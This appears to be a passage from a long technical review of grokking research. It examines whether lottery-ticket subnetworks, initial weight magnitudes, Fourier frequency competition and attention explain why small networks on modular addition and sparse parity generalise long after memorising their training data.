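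Masks from earlier in the same run were a better control, and were already available. They have the same starting weights, pruning method and sparsity, and differ only in how long the first network had trained. In the main network, masks from before about epoch 25,000 didn't lead to full generalisation, so the useful information enters the mask late, though apparently not all at once. The preprint compares transformer masks from epochs 2,000, 6,000, 10,000, 16,000 and 28,000, and the later the mask, the better the ticket did. The ticket from epoch 10,000, in the middle of the transition, was only slightly slower than the last two.

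Even this control is imperfect, because a network that has just memorised its training set has its largest weights where memorising needs them. An early mask keeps those weights and deletes others that the generalising solution may need, so it could be worse than no information at all. The gap between early and late masks may therefore exaggerate how much the late ones contribute.

### When does the mask take shape?

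Minegishi and colleagues also used the Jaccard distance, which measures how much two sets differ, to track the mask through training. For two masks, it is the number of weights that only one mask keeps, divided by the number that at least one keeps. Identical masks have a distance of 0. If two unrelated masks each keep 40% of the weights, about 48% of the weights are kept by only one mask and 64% by at least one, so the distance is about 0.75.

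The mask changed fastest while test accuracy was rising, and the same happened on polynomial regression and sparse parity. This is some evidence against the claim that the subnetwork is chosen early. If training had settled on the winning weights by the time the network fitted its training data, one might expect the mask to change little afterwards while the weights it had already picked out grew.

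But the mask at any moment lists only the weights that are large at that moment. Weights that training has already begun to favour could still be smaller than the ones that do the memorising, and they would enter the mask only when they overtook them. The mask would then change abruptly even if some other measurement had made the outcome clear long before. The norms in Merrill and colleagues' parity networks have the same limitation. The result counts against an early choice visible in the sizes of individual weights. It leaves open an early choice of frequencies, because many different sets of weights can represent the same wave.

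Other measurements in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* suggest a mixture of sudden and gradual change. The paper's final version treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links. The average number of links on the shortest path between two neurons grew as test accuracy rose and then levelled off, which is consistent with the network losing redundant connections. Clustering, the tendency of a neuron's neighbours to be linked to each other, fell over the same period and then settled at an intermediate value. But the Ramanujan gap, which compares the links with those of an ideally efficient sparse graph, declined steadily from the beginning of training, long before test accuracy changed.

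### What the mask brings with it

Minegishi and colleagues found wave patterns in the trained network's weight matrices and matching patterns in the grokked ticket's mask. The masks from SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and random pruning had no such patterns. This is probably the most revealing observation in the work, and it can be read as evidence both for and against the lottery-ticket explanation.

Suppose that one column of the first weight matrix ends training as a cosine with one cycle over the 67 numbers, peaking at 0 and reaching its trough at 33.5. Pruning by size keeps the weights with the largest absolute values. A mask that keeps 40% of this column therefore has ones from 61 to 66 and from 0 to 6, around the peak, and from 27 to 40, around the trough. The mask alone is enough to work out the wave's frequency and position, though not which of the two blocks is the peak. So resetting the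 weights to their initial values still leaves much of what the first run learned in the mask.

A mask can hold more than enough information to encode every answer. Specifying a choice of 40% of 115,000 weights takes about 112,000 bits, while the complete table of 2,211 answers takes only about 13,400. The mask doesn't directly copy the test answers, since the first network was never given them, but it can pass on the rule that the first network took 25,000 epochs to learn from the training examples.

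The delay therefore still occurs, but in the first run. If we count both runs, the ticket takes longer to generalise than an ordinary network. The experiment shows that a network generalises promptly when it starts with a good arrangement of connections. Nearly every explanation of grokking would predict that, including those based on falling weight norms or slow feature learning, because they all allow a network to start close to the generalising solution.

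This also weakens the argument by elimination, which concludes that "good subnetworks" are the explanation because the controls rule out initial norm and sparsity. The mask may instead help because it describes the finished solution. This explanation is also consistent with all the controls, and it doesn't require the original training to have worked by finding a lucky subnetwork in the starting weights.

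### Pruning a network that has memorised

One experiment in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* avoids the problem of hindsight. It starts with a network that has memorised its training set, freezes all the weights, and searches for connections to remove. If removing connections is enough to make the network generalise, the memorising network's weights must already contain the generalising solution.

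The search uses an existing algorithm called edge-popup. Every connection has a score, and only the connections with the highest scores take part in the computation. After each step, the algorithm changes the scores but not the weights:

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w.

α is the learning rate, w is the frozen weight and Z is the output of the neuron at the start of the connection, so Z · w is the signal that the connection would deliver. The middle factor, ∂L/∂I, is the rate at which the loss changes as the receiving neuron's input increases. If more input would lower the loss, this factor is negative, and the score of a connection that delivers a positive signal rises. Switched-off connections also have scores, so they can return.

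| Method | Test accuracy at epoch 600 | Test accuracy at epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-popup, with frozen weights | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Removing connections was faster at first, but ordinary training overtook it and was the only method to generalise completely. Weight decay finished within 2,000 epochs here, far sooner than in the detailed run, so the settings or starting point presumably differed. The comparison between the two methods is more informative than the absolute times.

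Reaching 92% accuracy without changing any weights is impressive, and it supports the claim that choosing connections can account for much of the generalisation. Its implications for normal training are less clear, because choosing among 115,000 connections is itself a powerful form of learning. According to a stronger version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough network contains subnetworks that perform well even when no weights have been trained. If so, edge-popup might do just as well on the untrained network, which would mean the memorising weights contributed nothing. Finding a good subnetwork by searching for one also doesn't show that gradient descent with weight decay, which adjusts all weights at once, follows a similar path.

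### Choosing connections during training

Leon's August 2026 experiments on sparse parity come closer to showing that selection during training affects the delay. He computed the mask during training instead of copying it from a finished run. Every ten epochs, he updated it to keep the 35% of input connections with the largest weights and disable the rest. The disabled weights stay in memory and can return at a later update if they rank among the largest. He calls this structural plasticity, after the way the brain adds and removes connections between neurons.

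His other main mechanism is homeostasis, which regulates how often each neuron is active. Every neuron has a threshold that its input must exceed, and a target of responding to 12% of the examples. If it responds to half of a batch, its threshold rises by 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.12) = 0.0038. If it responds too rarely, the threshold falls. This makes neurons more selective without directly changing their weights.

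The plain network reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 137 on average. Homeostasis alone reduced this average to 69, structural plasticity alone to 43, and the two together to 22. Adding five further mechanisms to these two made little difference. The table gives average epochs over 20 runs, with the ratio of the two averages in the last column.

| Mechanisms in use | Perfect training accuracy | Perfect test accuracy | Ratio |
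|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 137 | 2.0 |
| Homeostasis and gain modulation | 20 | 66 | 3.3 |
| All except homeostasis | 26 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Homeostasis and structural plasticity | 19 | 22 | 1.2 |
| All seven | 16 | 18 | 1.1 |

Gain modulation, which rescales each neuron's response, had little effect on this task, so the second row mostly reflects homeostasis. Homeostasis makes the network generalise earlier, but it speeds up fitting even more, so the delay gets longer by the measure that Minegishi and colleagues use. The ratio comes close to 1 only when structural plasticity is on. Leon describes both mechanisms as speeding up grokking, and both do make the network generalise earlier, but the selection of connections brings fitting and generalising close together in time.

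This result partly answers the objection about hindsight, because a mask based on the network's own current weights can shorten the delay within a single run. However, sparse parity is a favourable case because only three of the 40 inputs matter. The correct solution can do without more than 90% of the input connections, so a rule that deletes 65% of them suits the task well. In modular addition, every input matters. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit comes from which weights the mask keeps or from sparsity itself, which would require a comparison with a random mask of the same density.

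In his second task, noisy XOR, each input is a list of 40,000 numbers, nearly all of them noise. The examples form four clusters. Two at opposite ends of one axis belong to the first class, and two at opposite ends of another axis belong to the second, so no single straight boundary separates the classes. The network trains on 200 examples, about 5% of them mislabelled. The plain version fits them all but doesn't learn the rule within 5,000 steps.

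None of the 12 relevant configurations without homeostasis reached 90% test accuracy when Leon left all connections active, but all 12 did when he kept 35% of them, and seven reached 100%. Here the choice of connections determined whether the network generalised within the time allowed.

With homeostasis also switched on, keeping 35% of the connections made the network reach 90% test accuracy sooner in all 17 pairs of matching configurations, but it reached 100% later in 16 of them. A mask that removes misleading inputs early on may also remove some that the network needs for the last few examples. Leon trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, and when he tried other optimisers such as Adam, the results were substantially different and generally worse. Minegishi and colleagues used AdamW, a close relative of Adam, so his findings may not hold in their networks.

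### Do the original starting weights matter?

A lottery-ticket explanation requires favourable starting weights, and the standard way to check for them is Frankle and Carbin's control with fresh random weights. The equivalent test for grokking would be to apply the grokked network's mask to new random weights and check whether the delay returns. Minegishi and colleagues don't report this test, even in their appendices, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the mask.

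Other work on lottery tickets suggests that the mask would not transfer to a network with different starting weights. Jain, Adnan and colleagues report in *Winning Tickets from Random Initialization* that other random starting weights don't generalise well when pruned with a winning ticket's mask. To fix this, they first align the mask with the new network. One reason this could help is that hidden neurons are interchangeable. Neuron 5 in one network may do the same job as neuron 31 in another, so a mask made for the first network would delete the wrong connections in the second.

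The initial weights might matter less for modular addition. The mask in the example above marks the peak and trough of a wave whatever the weights are, and training might only need to make one block positive and the other negative. If a mask from a grokked network worked just as well on fresh weights, the information would lie in the mask, and the original weights would have contributed little to the ticket's success. If it worked only on the original weights, something about their values must have favoured the solution the network eventually found.

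## Can the winning features be predicted from the initial weights?

For modular addition, the initial weights partly predict which features will win. A trained network relies on only a few of the available frequencies, and these tend to be ones that started slightly stronger than the rest. But a strong start only improves a frequency's odds, and networks sometimes learn frequencies that were missing from their initial number representations. Most of the evidence is about predicting which features win, which is a different problem from predicting when the network generalises.

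### Strong starters tend to survive

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies addition modulo 59, which has 29 possible frequencies. The network turns each number into a list of 128 values, called its embedding, and passes the two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The researchers trained it on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, with strong weight decay so that it would grok quickly. This makes the set-up better suited to studying which frequencies win than why generalisation can take so long.

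The ticket here is a frequency in the embedding as a whole, not inside a single neuron. Each of the 128 positions in the list contains a wave at frequency k, with some magnitude M. Ding and colleagues' measure of a frequency's strength, its signal, is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes:

signal of k ∝ M₁² + M₂² + … + M₁₂₈².

Unlike a pruning mask, this measurement doesn't require a finished training run, so it avoids the problem of hindsight.

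At the start, all 29 signals are similar in strength. With random initial values like the ones Ding and colleagues used, a signal typically differs from the average by about 9%, and the strongest is about 18% above it. By the end of training, only three to five frequencies have a substantial signal, and the rest have decayed almost to zero.

To test whether the small initial differences matter, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, giving each network new hidden-layer weights and a new choice of training data. For each embedding, they calculated a frequency's survival rate, which is the share of the 50 networks in which it survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

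They also tested whether a strong initial signal causes a frequency to survive. They enlarged or shrank one frequency in the initial embedding, left the others unchanged and trained the network as usual. The altered frequency survived almost every time when it was much stronger than the rest and rarely when it was much weaker, so initial strength does affect a frequency's chance of survival.

The existence of a good representation at the start, however, doesn't predict which frequencies win. If an embedding has at least as many values per number as there are numbers, it almost certainly contains a perfect circle for every frequency, which some linear projection reveals. With 128 values per number and 59 numbers, circles for all 29 frequencies almost certainly exist before training begins. Ding and colleagues froze the embedding and trained only the hidden layers, which confirmed that the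 network can use these random circles. Test loss was much lower with more than 59 values per number than with fewer.

### What the initial signal leaves unexplained

A correlation of 0.85 means that initial signal accounts for about 72% of the variation in survival rates. Predicting a single run is harder. If a frequency survives in 25 of the 50 networks trained from one embedding, we might be able to predict that rate exactly from its initial signal, but we couldn't use the signal to predict which 25 networks will keep it.

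The 50 networks also started with different hidden-layer weights and training data, so measuring these too might predict the winning features better than the embedding's signal alone.

Ding and colleagues also measured each frequency's growth over the first four steps. Frequencies that grew faster, or decayed more slowly, survived more often. A simple classifier that combined this early growth with the signal correctly labelled 83.8% of frequencies as survivors or losers. But if three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, labelling all of them as losers is right 83 to 90% of the time. The classifier therefore did no better than this trivial rule, unless its data contained a more even mix of survivors and losers. Another measure, how closely a frequency's initial embedding resembles a circle, gave inconclusive results.

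The hardest frequencies for a lottery explanation to account for are those that grow from a signal at or near zero. In one test, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies strong signals and reduced all the others almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes the other died out and one of the near-zero frequencies grew instead. In another test, they trained a network, identified its strongest final frequency and restarted it with only that frequency in the embedding. It ended up with four, so at least three had grown from a signal of zero in the embedding, though the random hidden layers may have favoured them.

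When restarted with only the two frequencies that had been strongest at the end of training, the network solved the task using just those two, and its test loss fell sooner than when all 29 were present. With two randomly chosen frequencies, it had difficulty solving the task and ended up with at least three. This suggests that removing competing frequencies can speed up generalisation, although here, as with the grokked ticket, the experimenters had chosen which ones to keep from a completed run.

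### Frequencies as competing species

Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources. The main resource is the size of the embedding, and more frequencies survive when it is larger. Fewer survive when weight decay is stronger. Without weight decay, all frequencies survive and the network fails to generalise.

The surviving frequencies also work together. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from a trained network, it could no longer add. With two frequencies its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. A lottery with a single winner therefore describes this network poorly.

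To describe these interactions, they began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. In those equations, the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their population sizes. Applied to frequencies, this model had so many adjustable coefficients that it fitted the measured growth rates well but became unstable when used to reconstruct a whole training run. A simpler, linear model worked better:

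dxᵢ/dt = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. Frequency j helps frequency i grow if Aᵢⱼ is positive and slows its growth if Aᵢⱼ is negative. The model still tracked training reasonably well when a fitting method called Lasso set most coefficients to zero.

With 29 frequencies, the full linear model has 870 coefficients. Ding and colleagues estimated them from the same training run that the model then reproduced, so the model describes that run rather than predicting it. To predict a winner, they would need to know the coefficients before training or show that one set works for many runs. The linear form is also unrealistic near zero, because a strong rival could push a dead frequency's signal below zero, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

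Ding and colleagues used only the first 1,000 steps for the fit, because the loss gradient on the embedding peaked around step 100 and had almost vanished by step 1,000. After that, weight decay was the main influence on the signals. Most of the active competition in the embedding therefore took place in roughly the first 3% of training. This is evidence that the winning features are selected early, but in networks that grok quickly it doesn't establish that selection happens long before generalisation.

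### When the task sets the order

The initial weights matter most when nothing in the task favours one feature over another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a theory of networks that have one hidden layer and very small initial weights.

In this theory, every neuron starts out dormant, meaning that it is too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant neuron i has a utility:

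Uᵢ = average over inputs of (the neuron's output × the network's remaining error).

The error is the correct answer minus the current output, so a neuron with high utility would reduce the error if it grew. Training quickly turns each dormant neuron towards a direction with higher utility but increases its size much more slowly. Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output. The loss drops, the active neurons adjust to each other, and the neurons that are still dormant start to respond to the remaining error.

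For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues use neurons that square their input. A neuron of size s then grows at a rate proportional to 3Us². If U stays constant, the time it takes to reach a size of 1 is proportional to

(1/s − 1) / 3U.

A neuron that starts at size 0.01 takes 33/U to grow, while one that starts at 0.02 takes 16.3/U. Neurons that happen to start with a larger size or a better direction can therefore grow much sooner than the others.

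But the order in which the network learns the *frequencies* depends on how the inputs represent the numbers. Kunin and colleagues start with a list of p values and represent each number by shifting the list by that many places. Their theory predicts that the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of their magnitude in the list's Fourier transform. In a test with p = 20, the list combined frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with magnitudes in the ratio 4:2:1. A network with 18 hidden neurons learned them in that order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched the training run. The highest utility a neuron can reach is proportional to the cube of the magnitude, so a frequency with half the magnitude takes about eight times as long to emerge, other things being equal.

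Most grokking experiments encode each number as a one-hot vector, with a one in that number's position and zeros everywhere else. This encoding contains every frequency equally, so the starting weights and the choice of training data determine which frequencies win. Modular addition therefore resembles a lottery partly because of how researchers encode the numbers. If one feature were much more useful than the others, it would tend to win from almost any starting weights.

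The theory doesn't explain the grokking delay, because Kunin and colleagues train on every pair of numbers, which leaves no unseen examples to generalise to. The theory also doesn't include weight decay. A network with enough neurons eventually learns every frequency in the inputs, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that all frequencies survive without weight decay.

### Lucky neurons in sparse parity

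In sparse parity, the hidden bits are the only features worth learning, so the initial weights can influence only which neurons learn them and how quickly. Training might find the right combination of bits by chance. Barak and colleagues found that on small problems, the number of steps before networks suddenly learned n-bit parity with k hidden bits was roughly a power of n, with an exponent that grows with k. Blind search would take about as long, so the learning time can't rule out discovery by chance.

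Their argument against blind search is instead based on the gradient, which is stronger for the hidden bits than for the others, a difference they call a Fourier gap. Take a small example with five bits, where the correct answer is x₁x₂. A ReLU neuron starts with a weight of +1 on every bit and a positive output weight, so it is active whenever at least three of the bits are +1. The initial push on the weight of bit i is proportional to the average of

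x₁x₂ · xᵢ · (1 if the neuron is active, otherwise 0).

Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient is 3/16 for each of the two hidden bits and −1/16 for each of the other three, so it is already three times as strong on the hidden bits. If this difference persists, the weights on those bits steadily outgrow the others, and the network doesn't have to find the right bits by chance.

Luck can still determine how easily a particular neuron learns. Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, treat a network's width as a form of parallel search. A wider network is more likely to contain "lottery ticket" neurons, which can learn the hidden bits from less data. They also found that starting each neuron with only a few non-zero input weights helps.

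For example, suppose there are 40 input bits, three of them hidden, and each neuron starts out connected to ten bits chosen at random. A neuron has about a 1.2% chance of being connected to all three hidden bits. A layer of 50 neurons has a 46% chance of containing at least one such neuron, while a layer of 1,000 is almost certain to have one and will contain about 12 on average. Greater width therefore makes success more predictable, but which neurons succeed still depends on the random start. Progress can still be gradual, because a neuron with a good start still has to grow. The six to eight neurons that Merrill and colleagues found may also have started with favourable connections.

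### What does a winning ticket preserve?

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) looks for the head start in patterns of weights instead of individual weights. The networks learn logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. The task is simple enough to show what a useful pattern looks like before training, though this isn't a grokking experiment.

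A neuron can detect a clause by giving positive weight to all four of the clause's variables. Neurons that count against a yes answer typically develop one positive and three negative weights. Bebchuk and Shavit call these sign patterns "codes". An extra layer mixes the inputs before they reach the neurons, so one can see the codes only by combining both layers' weights. Bebchuk and Shavit call this combined view "feature space".

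Their ticket is a set of locations in feature space. Each location is one neuron's four weights for one clause. At each location in the ticket, the initial weights are close to a code that the trained full network uses. A set of locations is a ticket if some sufficiently sparse mask makes exactly those locations visible at the start and the masked network then trains to nearly the full network's accuracy. Several masks can reveal the same ticket.

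The following comparison uses networks with 32 hidden neurons. The trained mask comes from a full network that had finished training. The last column gives the share of final codes that started with at most one wrong sign.

| Network | First-layer weights | Test accuracy | Codes that started close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 55% |
| Trained mask, initial weights | 256 | 0.767 | 69% |
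| Trained mask, weights from epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 79% |
| No mask | 512 | 0.771 | 59% |

The random mask and the trained mask with initial weights had the same share of locations close to a code, about 37%, but with the trained mask, more of these locations later became codes. As with the masks from grokked networks, some of this advantage reflects what the first run had already learned.

The row without a mask is the most relevant to ordinary training. In that row, 59% of the locations that ended up with a code had started close to one, compared with 39% of all locations. Starting close therefore helps predict where a code will form, but only modestly. It is also fairly common by chance. Of the 16 possible sign patterns for four weights, five are within one sign of being all positive, and 11 are within one sign of having exactly one positive weight.

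Some promising locations lost their codes during training, especially on neurons that had several other potential codes. Whether a code survives therefore also depends on the other potential codes on its neuron, much as a frequency's survival can depend on competing frequencies. Retraining also often moved a clause's code to a different neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves families of codes but not their assignment to particular neurons. This is not very surprising for the all-positive codes, because the network has to detect every clause somewhere.

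They also applied a trained mask to fresh random weights, a control missing from Minegishi and colleagues' work on grokking. The mask lost part of its advantage, so in this task the original weights contributed something beyond the mask.

Finally, they tried to choose masks early, using only the patterns visible between epochs 0 and 20. Rules based on closeness to a code, or movement towards one, beat rules based on individual weights in most comparisons, but were only slightly more accurate than keeping the largest weights. In networks with 128 or more hidden neurons, all the rules they compared worked almost equally well, so here too the outcome depends less on finding the right ticket when the network is wider.

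### Which features win and when the network generalises

Knowing which features will win isn't enough to predict the delay before generalisation. Two networks could settle on the same frequencies equally early and still generalise thousands of steps apart, for example because one relies on memorised answers for longer. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) address this timing question in *Grokking as Structural Inference*. They argue that transformers need "Bayesian lottery tickets", but these have little to do with lucky initial weights.

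Attention sets how much information a transformer takes from each position in its input. For modular addition, the input has five positions: a start marker, a, a plus sign, b and an equals sign. Hidajat and colleagues define the ticket by two conditions. Attention must give at least a minimum share to every position that matters, here a and b, and the norm of the later layers' weights must lie within a suitable range. If the attention on a is close to zero, changing a barely changes what the later layers receive, so they can give different answers only if their output changes very steeply in response to tiny differences in their input.

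They attribute the delay to the later layers memorising the training set before attention has learned where to look. They prove that the loss gradient on each attention score is at most

2 · L · ‖W‖ · √(2 × training loss),

where L is the steepest response of the later layers and ‖W‖ is the size of the matrix that prepares the information attention passes on. Random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. Once memorisation has reduced the loss to 0.0001, this limit is more than 200 times lower, if the other factors stay the same. Attention then learns very slowly until weight decay weakens the memorisation and the loss rises again.

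To test this, they added a penalty that pulls attention towards an even split between a and b. Stronger penalties led to earlier generalisation, and the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength, down to a minimum delay. The later they switched the penalty on, the later the network generalised. This is good evidence that attention can affect when this transformer generalises. They also forced attention onto the wrong positions, and test accuracy stayed at chance even when they controlled the norm of the later layers. That result is less informative, because the network no longer received the numbers it had to add.

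With the penalty, networks whose later layers started from fresh random weights generalised at least as early as pruned lottery tickets did, so favourable starting weights in those layers are evidently not necessary for early generalisation. However, the penalty supplies information about where to attend, which an ordinary network has to learn from its training data. An untrained transformer that spreads its attention evenly also gives a and b a fifth each, so the attention condition can explain the delay only if the required minimum is higher than that. The networks of Ding and colleagues have no attention and receive both numbers directly, yet they still grok, so attention that is learned late can't be the general cause of the delay.

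## What do magnitudes and phases show while a network groks?

When a network has just fitted its training data, thousands of steps before it generalises, one frequency can already dominate each neuron, with its phases roughly aligned. The dominant frequencies then grow stronger while the others fade. This is fairly good evidence that the features form early, but weaker evidence that their growth causes the late jump in accuracy, because most of the researchers observed training without intervening in it.

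The most detailed record of magnitudes and phases during grokking comes from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, in which Jianliang He, Leda Wang and colleagues followed a small network. Its statistics are easy to misread without knowing what each would be by chance, because even a neuron with random weights has a strongest frequency.

### From weights to waves

Take the weights w(0), w(1), …, w(p−1) that connect one neuron to the p possible inputs. For each frequency k, compute

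A = (2/p) × the sum over j of w(j) cos(2πkj/p)

B = (2/p) × the sum over j of w(j) sin(2πkj/p).

The magnitude is M = √(A² + B²), and the phase is the angle whose cosine is A/M and whose sine is −B/M. The same calculation on the neuron's output weights gives an output magnitude and phase. The dominant frequency is the one with the largest magnitude. The phase misalignment D is twice the input phase minus the output phase at that frequency.

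The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how far a neuron's weights concentrate on a few waves. With p = 23 there are 23 coefficients: one constant, 11 cosines and 11 sines. The IPR is

(c₁⁴ + c₂⁴ + … + c₂₃⁴) / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c₂₃²)².

A neuron that contains one clean wave can have an IPR anywhere from 0.5 to 1, depending on the wave's phase, because He and colleagues count sine and cosine coefficients separately. The IPR is 1 if only one of the two coefficients is non-zero, but it is (81 + 256)/625, or about 0.54, if the cosine coefficient is 3 and the sine coefficient is 4. The average over all phases is 0.75, so an average IPR of about 0.75 across neurons would mean that they are completely clean, not three-quarters of the way there. Adding the squared sine and cosine coefficients at each frequency before calculating the IPR would avoid this problem.

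Fourier entropy is another measure of the same concentration. It equals −Σ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is frequency k's share of the neuron's total squared magnitude. Dividing by log 11, the largest possible value for 11 frequencies, puts it on a scale from 0 (one frequency) to 1 (all equally strong).

The following values are for p = 23. The first column of numbers gives the average for random weights.

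| Statistic | Random weights | Clean, aligned neuron |
|---|---|---|
| IPR, sines and cosines counted separately | 0.12 | 0.5 to 1 (average 0.75) |
| IPR, sines and cosines combined | 0.16 | 1 |
| Strongest frequency's share of squared magnitude | 27% | 100% |
| Fourier entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Size of sin D, ignoring its sign | 0.64 | 0 |
| cos D | 0 | 1 |

So the strongest frequency in a random neuron has about three times the average share. A picture of a few neurons, each with one bright frequency, is convincing only if that frequency's share is much larger than that.

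### What the statistics can miss

He and colleagues track alignment by averaging |sin D| over the neurons. |sin D| is zero when D is zero, which is alignment, but also when D is 180 degrees, where the neuron's wave is upside down and its trough falls on the right answer. The average of cos D distinguishes the two, since it is 1 for alignment and −1 for opposition. The ambiguity probably doesn't matter much in their run, because in their theory a frequency's magnitudes grow at a rate proportional to cos D, and D moves away from 180 degrees towards zero, although the curve of |sin D| alone doesn't confirm this.

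The results also depend on which frequency the researcher follows. At the start of training, a neuron's strongest input frequency usually differs from its strongest output frequency, and either may differ from the one that eventually wins. Tracing the winning frequency back from the end of training uses hindsight, as Merrill and colleagues did when they traced their winning neurons.

The IPR ignores size, so a fading neuron with a tiny, clean wave counts as much as a neuron with a large one. The weight norm measures only size, so it can stay nearly flat while the weights reorganise thoroughly. Suppose a neuron has one wave of magnitude 3 and ten of magnitude 1. The squared magnitudes add up to 19, and the leading wave supplies 47% of the total. If the leading wave grows to 4 while the others each shrink to 0.5, the total only falls to 18.5, but the leading wave now supplies 86% of it.

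A network can fail even when every neuron has perfect scores. He and colleagues built predictors out of 128 neurons with ideal wave-shaped weights and varied the spread of their phases. The loss was practically zero when the phases were spread all around the circle, but 4.82 when they were confined to a fifth of it, which is worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability. Each neuron's output contains unwanted waves besides the useful one, and these cancel only if the neurons' phases differ enough. Averages of the IPR and |sin D| don't show whether this cancellation happens.

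### A network of 512 neurons learns to add

In the grokking run, He and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. They trained it on 75% of the 529 ordered pairs, with a weight decay of 2.0.

Like the network of Minegishi and colleagues, this one always gives the same output for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. With a random split, we would expect about 72% of the test pairs to have their mirror image in the training set. Test accuracy had reached about 70% by the end of memorisation. A map of the results shows that the network was right on every training pair and its mirror image, and wrong on all the other test pairs.

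This leaves a small test of real generalisation. On average, a split like this one has about 37 test pairs whose mirror image is not in the training set, or about 22 separate sums if we count 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one. The delay is easy to see in this run, but it involves only a couple of dozen sums.

Memorisation came in two stages. After about 1,000 training steps, the network had learned the sums that appear in the training set in both orders, but its accuracy on training sums that appear in only one order had dropped to zero, below chance. This makes sense, because a sum that appears twice counts twice in the loss. The network then memorised the remaining sums, which also gave it the right answers to the same sums in reverse order in the test set. A rise in test accuracy at this stage is therefore part of memorisation.

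At around step 2,200, when memorisation ended, most of the structure was already visible. The average misalignment had fallen and the IPR had risen considerably. A map of the first 20 neurons shows that each had one dominant frequency, with weaker waves at other frequencies. He and colleagues call this a "perturbed Fourier solution" because it resembles the clean solution but has extra waves, which fit the training examples and cause errors on unseen sums.

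Between then and about step 10,000, the dominant waves kept growing while the others shrank. The weight norm rose throughout, and test loss fell sharply. By the end of this stage, the training loss was close to zero and test accuracy was approaching 100%. After that, the loss had little further effect on the weights, and weight decay became the main influence. The norm fell, the remaining unwanted waves slowly disappeared, and test accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

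### Early favourites and late growth

This run supports early choice in the sense that one frequency stands out in each neuron by the time the network has fitted its training data, at step 2,200. That is about a fifth of the way to the turning point at step 10,000. Ding and colleagues also found that most of the active competition between frequencies happened early.

The grokking run is weaker evidence that the initial weights decide which frequency wins in each neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* predicts that the winner is the frequency with the largest initial magnitudes and the smallest misalignment. But its theory describes neurons that square their input and train on every pair without weight decay, while the grokking run used ReLU neurons, incomplete data and strong weight decay. To test whether the prediction holds in the grokking run, one could record the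 predicted winner for all 512 neurons at step zero, compare it with the leader at step 2,200, and then compare that leader with the final winner. Random guessing would be right for about one neuron in 11.

The lottery also matters less here than in a network that keeps only a few frequencies. In a run on the complete data, He and colleagues found that the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, or about 47 neurons per frequency. If the same holds when the network groks, the lottery determines each neuron's frequency, but the network ends up with every frequency regardless of the outcome. Ding and colleagues studied a different kind of selection, in which most frequencies disappear from the entire network.

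The drop in test loss is hard to attribute to amplification because the dominant waves grew while the others shrank, and either change could have caused it. At the learning rate of 0.0001 that He and colleagues give for their experiments, weight decay takes 0.02% off every weight per step. Between steps 2,200 and 10,000, a wave that the loss no longer supported would shrink to about a fifth of its size, so pruning alone could account for much of the change.

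One could separate the two by taking the saved weights from step 2,200, deleting every frequency except the dominant one from each neuron, and measuring test accuracy without further training. If the network then adds correctly, the dominant waves were already strong enough and only the other frequencies were causing errors. If it still fails, the dominant waves had to grow or become better aligned before the network could add correctly.

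### Filtering the transformer's outputs

Nanda and colleagues had done something similar in 2023 with the outputs of their transformer, which used five key frequencies to add modulo 113. At many points during training, they applied two filters to the scores the network gave each possible answer. For restricted loss, they kept only the waves at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. For excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data.

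A network that has only memorised should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, because its answers don't depend on the key frequencies. A network that adds by combining waves should have a low restricted loss and a high excluded loss. In four more runs with different random seeds, removing the key frequencies from the finished networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, compared with 4.7 for random guessing.

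In the main run, the training loss and the excluded loss fell during the first 1,400 epochs, so the network was memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose because the network depended more and more on the key frequencies to get its training data right. The restricted loss began to fall during the same period. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, and the transition was over by about epoch 14,000.

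Nanda and colleagues call the three stages memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Circuit formation is the best evidence in this literature for steady growth while the test curve is flat. During training, the network was more accurate when they kept only the key frequencies than when they left it unfiltered. So part of the ability to generalise was present before it appeared in test accuracy, and the rest of the network's output was hiding it.

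This suggests that cleanup affects the timing of the jump, which weakens the claim that growth alone causes it. But growth continues after cleanup starts. Restricted loss, which leaves out the clutter, kept falling after epoch 9,400, so the useful part of the output was still improving as test loss dropped.

Weight decay seems to matter for growth as well as for cleanup. In a run without it, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the generalising circuit didn't form. All five seeds finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. So even with identical settings, we can't predict when a network will generalise just by knowing when it fits its training data.

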